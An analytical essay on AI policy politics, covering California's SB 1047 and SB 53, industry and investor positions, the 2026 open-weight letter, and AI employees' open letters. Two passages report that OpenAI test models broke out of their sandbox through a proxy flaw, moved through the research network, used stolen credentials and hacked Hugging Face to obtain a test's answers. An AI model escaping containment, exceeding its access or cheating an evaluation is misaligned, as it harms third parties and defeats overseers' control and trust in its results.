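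In one respect, SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047. It allows fines when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident. After the August amendments, SB 1047 allowed fines for safety violations only if they caused harm or imminent danger.

Wiener had wanted a stricter law. Earlier drafts of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million, and let the attorney general change which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly committee, the legislature removed or weakened all of these provisions to meet opponents' concerns. It also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those in which someone was hurt.

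### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 before it passed. It told legislators the bill would formalise what Anthropic and its main competitors already did and avoid the "prescriptive technical mandates" proposed the year before. It also argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and publish less about them.

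| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Position on SB 53 before Newsom signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None registered, but asked Newsom for another way to comply |
| Google | Opposed | None registered |
| Meta | Opposed | None registered, but mildly approved once it had passed |
| Microsoft | Reportedly neutral | None registered |
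| xAI | Musk in favour | None registered |

Meta's approval was faint. It called the bill a step in the right direction and said there were areas for improvement.

Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless the legislature made more changes. A company can oppose a bill through its trade association without being listed as an opponent itself, so Google's and Meta's silence does not show that they were neutral.

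But their joint letter was much milder than the Chamber's statements about SB 1047. They thanked Wiener for his amendments, asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and objected to $1 million penalties for what might be a paperwork error. Their best point was that SB 53 judged developers by their size. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model, and quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on size.

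### What OpenAI asked Newsom for

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says only that OpenAI did not support it until Newsom signed it. OpenAI now says it has supported the law, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53 first among the state measures the company has backed.

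The main evidence from the time is a letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto.

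OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Lehane's proposal, it would therefore have satisfied California's law without doing anything more, and the state would have had no separate rules to enforce against it. OpenAI had not formally opposed SB 53, but it had asked the governor for an exemption that would have made the law almost irrelevant to the company.

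Lehane also warned that badly designed rules could hinder AI as California's environmental review law had hindered house building. The next day, OpenAI (2025) argued in a published summary that large companies could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not. This complaint was strange because the bill's main duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

The final bill gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of some state duties, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. Signing the European code does not count as a substitute. It is not clear whether Lehane's letter influenced this provision.

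### Whether Anthropic's support changed either result

The split among AI companies over SB 1047 changed the bill's text but did not get it signed. Newsom vetoed the bill even though Amodei had written to him that a leading developer could comply, Musk had publicly supported it, and AI company employees had sent a letter asking him to sign. Wiener had amended the bill partly to satisfy Anthropic. The split may also have helped with a few legislators, but the amended bill had already left committee when Amodei wrote, and nobody has identified a vote that he changed.

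Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed, but the endorsement came very late, which weakens the case for giving the company more credit for this bill. Anthropic's letter praises the confidential summaries of internal risks, which the legislature added in the amendments of 5 September 2025, and a legislative committee quoted the letter at a hearing on 11 September. That committee had already approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0, and the Senate had passed the bill by 37 to 0. The Senate vote is weak evidence of support for the final law, however, because the California Legislature's own analysis attributes the framework and reporting duties to the Assembly's later amendments.

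The governor's expert report is a more likely explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53. He had promised in his SB 1047 veto message that California would act, and he then chose the experts who would advise him how. If he had vetoed a bill based on their report, he would have needed a new excuse. Li's involvement was especially useful to him because nobody could dismiss her as a supporter of SB 1047. The report gave Newsom the kind of political cover that Eisenhower got from his new science advisers in 1958.

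Even so, the legislature did not follow the report closely. Legislators removed the audits, although the experts had stressed independent evaluation, and adopted a threshold based on a developer's size, which the experts had advised against. The report seems to have made it politically safe to pass some kind of law while leaving the details to negotiation.

Those negotiations made the bill much easier to accept. The trade groups had called SB 1047 impossible to repair, but a year later they asked for longer deadlines in SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047 in their own names, and none of them registered opposition to SB 53. Other states took a similar approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined three state bills on frontier AI and found that all of them focused on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

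National politics had also changed. In 2024 OpenAI could point to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and to several bills in Congress as reasons for California to wait. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 also mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had still passed no law on frontier models when SB 53 reached Newsom. By then New York's legislature had approved a similar bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, the companies might have faced a harsher law in another state.

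Because all of these changes came between the two bills, their separate effects cannot be measured. The order of events still suggests that Anthropic's endorsement mattered least. Newsom had committed to legislation a year earlier, his experts had reported in June, and the legislature had already weakened the text. The endorsement made it harder for opponents to argue that no developer could accept the bill. But Newsom had received much the same reassurance about SB 1047, when the other conditions were missing, and it had not persuaded him.

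Anthropic probably had more influence over the law's contents. SB 53 closely resembles the changes Anthropic requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. Some of this may be coincidence, since other companies and trade groups also wanted lighter duties. One large difference is that SB 53 has no rule on shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Amodei had also told Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone might let companies announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which comes fairly close to requiring only transparency, although it does fine companies that break their own promises.

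### The incidents that SB 53 missed

One of the legislature's concessions soon limited what AI companies had to disclose. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI revealed the hack voluntarily.

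SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of a model's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed whether an event met that condition, but the bill would not have required anyone to be injured before a company had to report.

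On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom about this kind of burden on small companies. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's conduct during the debate over SB 53, found its claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers did not yet understand that a model could be dangerous before its release, and he thought it helped for them to hear this from OpenAI.

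## Where investors, chip makers and open-model developers stood

SB 1047 would not have applied to some of its harshest critics. Andreessen Horowitz is a large venture capital firm, and Y Combinator trains and funds start-ups in exchange for shares. Neither trains frontier models, but both campaigned against the bill in the summer of 2024.

### The founders' campaign against SB 1047

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator. It warned that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech" and that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*). Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its own letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

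The claim about jail was wrong. The bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, so a developer who tested honestly and missed something would not have committed a crime. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August anyway. His reply to the investors, published before the August amendments, also went too far by insisting that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic asked the legislature to restrict penalties where no harm had occurred, which suggests that the bill did not already do so.

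The founders' complaint about compliance costs was weak too, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up that had raised $50 million could not have reached that threshold even by spending it all on one model. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that the state could later raise or lower the threshold. That is true, but the same objection applies to any law with a numerical threshold.

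Their argument about open-weight models was better. Many start-ups build products on models that larger companies give away, and people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times. Meta argued that developers would publish less if they could be held responsible for what strangers did with their models. The threshold would have protected start-ups from the bill's duties, but not from losing a supplier that stopped publishing. That loss would have been limited, because developers could still have freely published models that cost less to train.

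Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, shared the bill's aim of making developers more accountable but objected that it overlooked large models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 became law, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by July 2026 China dominated open-weight models anyway, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The bill might have made this happen sooner.

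Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety supported the bill, thought venture capitalists would have opposed it whatever it contained. Their business model suggests he was partly right. A venture fund loses money on many of its companies and depends on a few that grow enormously. A threshold exempts a start-up only until it succeeds on that scale, so the rules would eventually apply to the companies the fund depends on.

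At least one technology investor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, funded some of the groups that backed SB 1047. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of such groups as "EA just doing EA things". He meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so his grants show that an investor in AI may be willing to pay for a campaign to restrain it, although they are not the same as an endorsement from a venture fund.

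### The open-weight statement of July 2026

Two years later, many others took the same side as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. In July 2026 a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter defending open-weight models. It had 25 corporate signatories at first, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) recorded 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and the list had about 270 later that month. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

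Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it. But the signatories opposed a ban. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would leave the country vulnerable if one of them failed. They asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

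Most of the signatories had an obvious commercial interest in cheap, plentiful models.

| Type of signatory | Examples | How open-weight models help its business |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Every model runs on chips, whoever trained it |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Customers rent computers to run models they have downloaded |
| Business software companies | SAP, ServiceNow, Snowflake | They can add AI features without paying a frontier developer's prices |
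| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | Their start-ups can build on models that somebody else paid to train |

OpenAI's and Google's support is harder to explain, because both mostly sell access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that if open models prevail, AI becomes more like a commodity and companies such as OpenAI may see their profit margins shrink. Both companies still joined within days. Google also rents out computing power, so it has something to gain. OpenAI most likely signed because it gave up little by doing so. The letter's signatories asked the government to hold back but did not commit to publishing any models themselves, and a company that refused to sign risked looking as if it wanted a ban on its competitors.

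### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic took that risk and was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, Axios reported. Dario Amodei explained why in a separate statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments.

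He proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which Chinese companies use to copy some of the abilities of American models. He also proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence could take years to make and distribute. He wanted tests to settle the matter.

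Both sides of the debate over open models could cite the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI models that month. Those models were closed and being tested, so keeping their weights secret had not kept them under control. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so its staff used open models instead. But OpenAI could shut its own models down, whereas nobody could have recalled equally capable open models after thousands of people had downloaded them.

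Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. It opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would have been the crudest form of protection, but its other proposals would still help it commercially. A crackdown on distillation would make its products harder to copy, and a fair safety test would probably be harder for an open model to pass, because users can strip out the model's safeguards. None of this makes the proposals wrong, but it gave other companies reasons to resist them apart from any doubts about the danger.

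### Owners and suppliers with their own positions

Amazon signed the letter that Anthropic refused to sign, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) described Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Google, another shareholder, also signed, and had opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic was negotiating over the bill. Such financial ties are common across the industry. Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, and by 2023 it had invested in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, as Cohere's chief executive discussed in Axios' *What they're saying* (2023).

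Cross-ownership therefore did not give these companies a common position. Amazon's signature is evidence that it disagreed with Anthropic about the letter, but not that it tried to change Anthropic's position. If Amazon did try, it failed, though the attempt might have left no public trace because a private company's largest investors can call its chief executive directly.

Amazon also had little reason to try very hard. It makes money when Anthropic's models sell and when customers rent its computers to run someone else's. Anthropic's politics were not visibly hurting the investment either. Business customers kept paying premium prices, and Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, ahead of OpenAI.

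Mizruchi's account of the postwar American banks suggested that a financier with interests across an industry might settle the industry's disputes. Nvidia comes closest to having such interests in AI, since it profits whichever developer wins. But the banks were cautious because they wanted their loans repaid, whereas Nvidia wants to sell more chips. By taking a side in the dispute over open weights, its chief executive helped to isolate one of Nvidia's large customers.

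### Nvidia and Cohere on slowing down

*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower AI development, while supporters of open-weight models were far less keen. Huang became the best-known opponent of a slowdown. He had been arguing with Amodei in public since at least June 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that safe development should happen in the open and not "in a dark room". In a July 2026 interview with Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he suggested that some companies wanted regulations that would benefit them.

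On 6 September Huang announced that AGI, meaning AI with roughly a person's general abilities, had arrived. He credited a new OpenAI model and promised 400,000 more of the processors that run such systems. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

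Nine days later, at a conference in San Francisco, Amodei argued for slowing down. Huang then told the same audience that the industry needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). That week he also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) saw this as a hardening of his position, because in August he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

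In his next interview, which Dina (2026) reported on 23 September in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang said that companies should not release products they could not control, and that if they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He supported outside safety auditors. But he denied that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down, and he objected to companies asking for antitrust relief so that they could slow down together.

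Huang's statements are more consistent than they first appear. He thinks each company is responsible for its own products and that existing liability law is enough to punish careless companies, so he rejects new statutes and a collective slowdown. His support for auditors is harder to reconcile with this view, because without a new law any company could refuse to hire them, and the most reckless company would have the most reason to refuse.

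The position also suits Nvidia's interests as a chip seller. If one laboratory pauses, its rivals can buy the processors it does not need, but an industry-wide slowdown would cut total demand. Testing does not threaten sales in the same way. Huang expected the computing power used for evaluation to grow tenfold, and Nvidia would supply much of it.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, raised a different objection. He wrote on 13 September in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them. He called the large laboratories' plan to coordinate their pace a cartel. As a warning, he cited the American securities regulator's decision in 1975 to give three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings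 to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

The comparison is a fair warning about auditors whom AI companies choose and pay, but it is less relevant to whether development should slow. Cohere might even gain from a pause in frontier development, because smaller developers would have time to catch up. It would lose if the leading companies wrote standards around their own methods, or if official approval of those companies led customers to buy from them.

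Cohere's customers include banks, telephone companies and defence ministries, and much of its appeal is that it makes them less dependent on Silicon Valley. In April 2026 it agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Canada and Germany had signed a technology alliance two months earlier. Because Cohere sells independence from the American laboratories, it would find it hard to accept rules set by them. Gomez might accept a public regulator that consulted smaller companies, but Huang would still object to new regulation.

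### Many customers instead of one government

Weapons contractors could stay quiet during the nuclear freeze campaign because the Defense Department, their only important customer, was making their case. AI suppliers have thousands of customers, none of which can speak for all the suppliers or order them to stop. The suppliers therefore defend their interests in public, which makes their differences much easier for campaigners to see.

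Private customers also make it safer for a company to quarrel with the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Three months later Anthropic was the most valuable start-up in the world. Livermore could not have survived a similar break with Washington, because it could not legally have sold its nuclear weapons to anyone else.

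But the variety of interests makes it harder to trade concessions for consent. Kennedy could promise the weapons laboratories more underground tests, and Clinton could promise them money, because the federal government controlled both. No official could easily compensate both Nvidia for lost chip sales and a venture fund for companies that never grew. A concession to one company may also hurt another. For example, tighter limits on chip exports would please Anthropic but take customers away from Nvidia.

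SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public network of computers that researchers and small companies could use instead of relying on the big cloud providers. Start-ups might have been expected to want this, but Y Combinator and its founders still tried to defeat the bill in 2024. The signatories of the 2026 letter asked the government for help much like CalCompute.

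## AI company employees who asked for limits

Investors and chip makers can lobby for themselves, but an AI company's employees cannot speak for the company and may lose their jobs or a fortune if they contradict it. Employees still signed three public letters asking for limits between June 2024 and July 2026. The number of signatories grew from 13 on the first letter to more than a thousand on the last, including the chief executive of Anthropic.

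### The right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 4 June 2024) said that AI companies knew far more about the risks of their systems than they were required to disclose. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling the public about those risks. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mainly cover illegal activity and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

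The employees asked companies to promise not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares or other benefits, but they did not ask any company to slow down. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and the freedom to raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted to be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation if those channels failed.

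Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or forfeit stock options that could be worth millions of dollars, according to a Vox report cited by The Markup. The company said it had since removed those terms.

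Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI earlier that year, gave an example of what he thought employees should be able to report. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the required approval. Few outsiders could have discovered this on their own.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), with three paragraphs from the letter. The committee recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, and the legislature expanded the bill's provisions. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that insiders had reported feeling muzzled. That summer, in a letter reproduced by Longterm Wiki, a member of Congress asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

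The letter was not the committee's only reason to act, since the Vox report had also embarrassed OpenAI. But the committee quoted the dissenting employees at length when explaining the bill's purpose, which is unusually direct evidence that they affected its text.

SB 53 later put a narrower version of the 2024 signatories' request into law. It protects safety staff from retaliation and requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The signatories had wanted the channel to reach an independent organisation as well. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that the legislature had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people and certain kinds of threat.

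### The staff letter for SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, California's AI bill, which was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

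Most of the signatories were not defying an employer. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories and cited the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Among the others, Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google, and Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, whose chief executive had written favourably about the bill. The head of legal at xAI signed without contradicting his employer, because Elon Musk also supported the bill.

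Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, 20 days after the employees endorsed it. They were well placed to say that testing was feasible. But Newsom mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored how people used them, and working at a company such as OpenAI gave the employees no special authority on that question.

### The escape that preceded the 2026 letter

The third letter followed the hacking of Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026. OpenAI was testing several of its models, including one it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, which measures the ability to break into software. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability.

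The test computers had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a proxy server that fetched them. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get into OpenAI's research network, where they moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, and used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database. They also got into four accounts on other services. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

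Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause training and that it was the first he had felt "viscerally," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The breach probably explains why the letter drew attention better than it explains why people signed it. Only one of the 70 signatories who left public comments mentioned the breach. Most wrote about the speed of progress and the pressure of competition, which had also worried their employers. On 4 June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Within days OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow frontier development, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

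### What the 2026 signatories requested

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might then need to buy time, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

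The employees did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want one. They also did not define the tools. Outside experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that a competitor had slowed down. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, said the idea needed much more clarity.

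The letter's vagueness helped attract signatures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic could sign it although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and so could Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who thought the world might soon urgently need a slowdown or an indefinite ban. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter as about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought it understated the danger. He especially objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing needing a little extra care.

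Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had co-sponsored SB 1047. Far more current employees signed the letter than had publicly supported that bill.

### Who signed

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous.

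| Company | Signatories at launch | Share of all signatories | Signatories as a share of staff, that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | No headcount |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | No headcount |

The last column comes from Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quoted. Trask divided slightly later counts (546, 350 and 199) by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. His Google figure is doubtful because the headcount of 10,219 seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people elsewhere at Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's own rate was probably lower.

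Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees, but nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening, although their chief executive had. This does not mean they disagreed, since some may not have seen the letter or may avoid petitions. The rates also count sales and support staff, and thezvi thought far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people had signed. Well-known signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who led AI safety at Google DeepMind. Musk's AI company was notably absent from the list.

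Just under a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, compared with nearly half in June 2024. Dozens of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic. They can hardly have feared punishment for agreeing with Dario Amodei, so some signatories presumably stayed anonymous to avoid public attention. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, Willison noted, including Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a competitor.

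### Whether a letter that managers endorse is dissent

Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed the help to OpenAI researchers, so it is unclear whether they were acting for the company.

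Most of the signatories wanted something their employers had already asked for in June, so signing was not dissent. A few went further in their comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Only one of the 70 comments, by Swante Scholz of Google, singled out the writer's own employer for criticism. Scholz worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

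The milder request, two years of rapid progress and the growth of the companies probably account for much of the increase in signatures since 2024. The endorsements alone do not seem to explain it, because Meta's contingent grew about as fast as OpenAI's without one. OpenAI's grew from 15 current employees who opposed the company over SB 1047 to 330 who agreed with it, while Meta's grew from three to 62. On the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

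Meta's signatories came closest to openly disagreeing with their management. They included its chief scientist and a vice president, Dawn Song, whose evaluation work involved ExploitGym. But Zuckerberg had criticised other companies' rhetoric, not the letter, and a company can without contradiction favour wide access to AI and support research on how to slow it down.

In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, which meant asking them to turn down business. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

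Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the July signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who could at least slow down one company, but it makes less sense for an engineer, who can only quit. Amodei's best answer, given in the letter, is that less careful competitors would overtake a company that slowed down alone. Critics also suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller ones out.

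The letter may still have been useful to campaigners. One anonymous Anthropic signatory wrote that many politicians thought the companies' claims about AI might be marketing. A thousand employees agreeing with their executives could reduce that suspicion, though not as much as if they had spoken against their employers' wishes. Campaigners can also quote a company's endorsement if it later lobbies against a bill. Congressman Ted Lieu soon linked the letter to a proposed AI "kill-switch" bill.

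It is harder to show that the letter changed anyone's decision. According to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026), Altman told reporters on 29 July that he supported legislation to slow AI development. But in June he had already signed OpenAI's call for a way to do so. OpenAI later asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, including shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself, but this too continued a policy the company had adopted before the letter.

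### AI employees and weapons scientists

Hugh DeWitt and Roy Woodruff, who worked at Livermore, could not reveal classified information without risking prison, and their director had no power to release them from the secrecy laws. AI employees can speak much more easily because they are bound mostly by contracts, which a company can change when they become embarrassing, as OpenAI did in 2024. Officials still depend on these employees or their companies to learn what internal models can do, because outsiders can test only the models they have access to. The most capable model in the July breach was an internal prototype.

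Share ownership has no real counterpart at the weapons laboratories. Livermore punished DeWitt by withholding pay rises, whereas an AI employee may have millions of dollars in shares. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" looking for ways to give money away. Once they can sell their shares, they can afford to resign and even to finance a campaign. Until then, they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

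Owning shares also makes the signatories' motives harder to judge. A slowdown might cost them money by delaying products that investors are counting on. But if it held back every competitor equally, it might preserve the leading companies' advantage and make their shares more valuable.

AI employees can also change employers without changing profession. A nuclear weapons designer who fell out with Livermore could go only to Los Alamos, which the same university ran. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the right-to-warn letter as former OpenAI employees and the 2026 letter as Anthropic employees. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

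This freedom protects individual critics, but it can weaken dissent in the companies they leave. If worried employees keep moving to Anthropic, its managers will hear from people who mostly agree with them, and managers at competing companies will hear fewer objections. The high rate of signatures at Anthropic is consistent with such moves, although its employees may also have been following their chief executive's example.

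Weapons scientists had better access to government than AI company employees do. Hans Bethe's panel advised the National Security Council, and six members of Congress asked Livermore for Ray Kidder's help. AI employees have mostly had to publish open letters, while their chief executives meet officials in person. Axios reported that Altman discussed tools for pacing development with the White House. Employees who agree with him therefore have someone to take their views to the government, while those who disagree have to find a legislator willing to listen, as the right-to-warn signatories did in Sacramento.

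### Whether to leave

An employee who thinks a frontier developer is taking too many risks can resign or stay and press for change from inside. There is some support for both choices. Everyone from OpenAI who signed the 2024 letter by name had already left the company, and Kokotajlo could describe what he had seen there because he no longer had a job to protect. Resignations also deprive a company of skilled labour. But former employees soon know less about unreleased models, and a company needs people to find the flaws in its safeguards before the models do. The 2026 letter attracted attention largely because its signatories were still building the technology.

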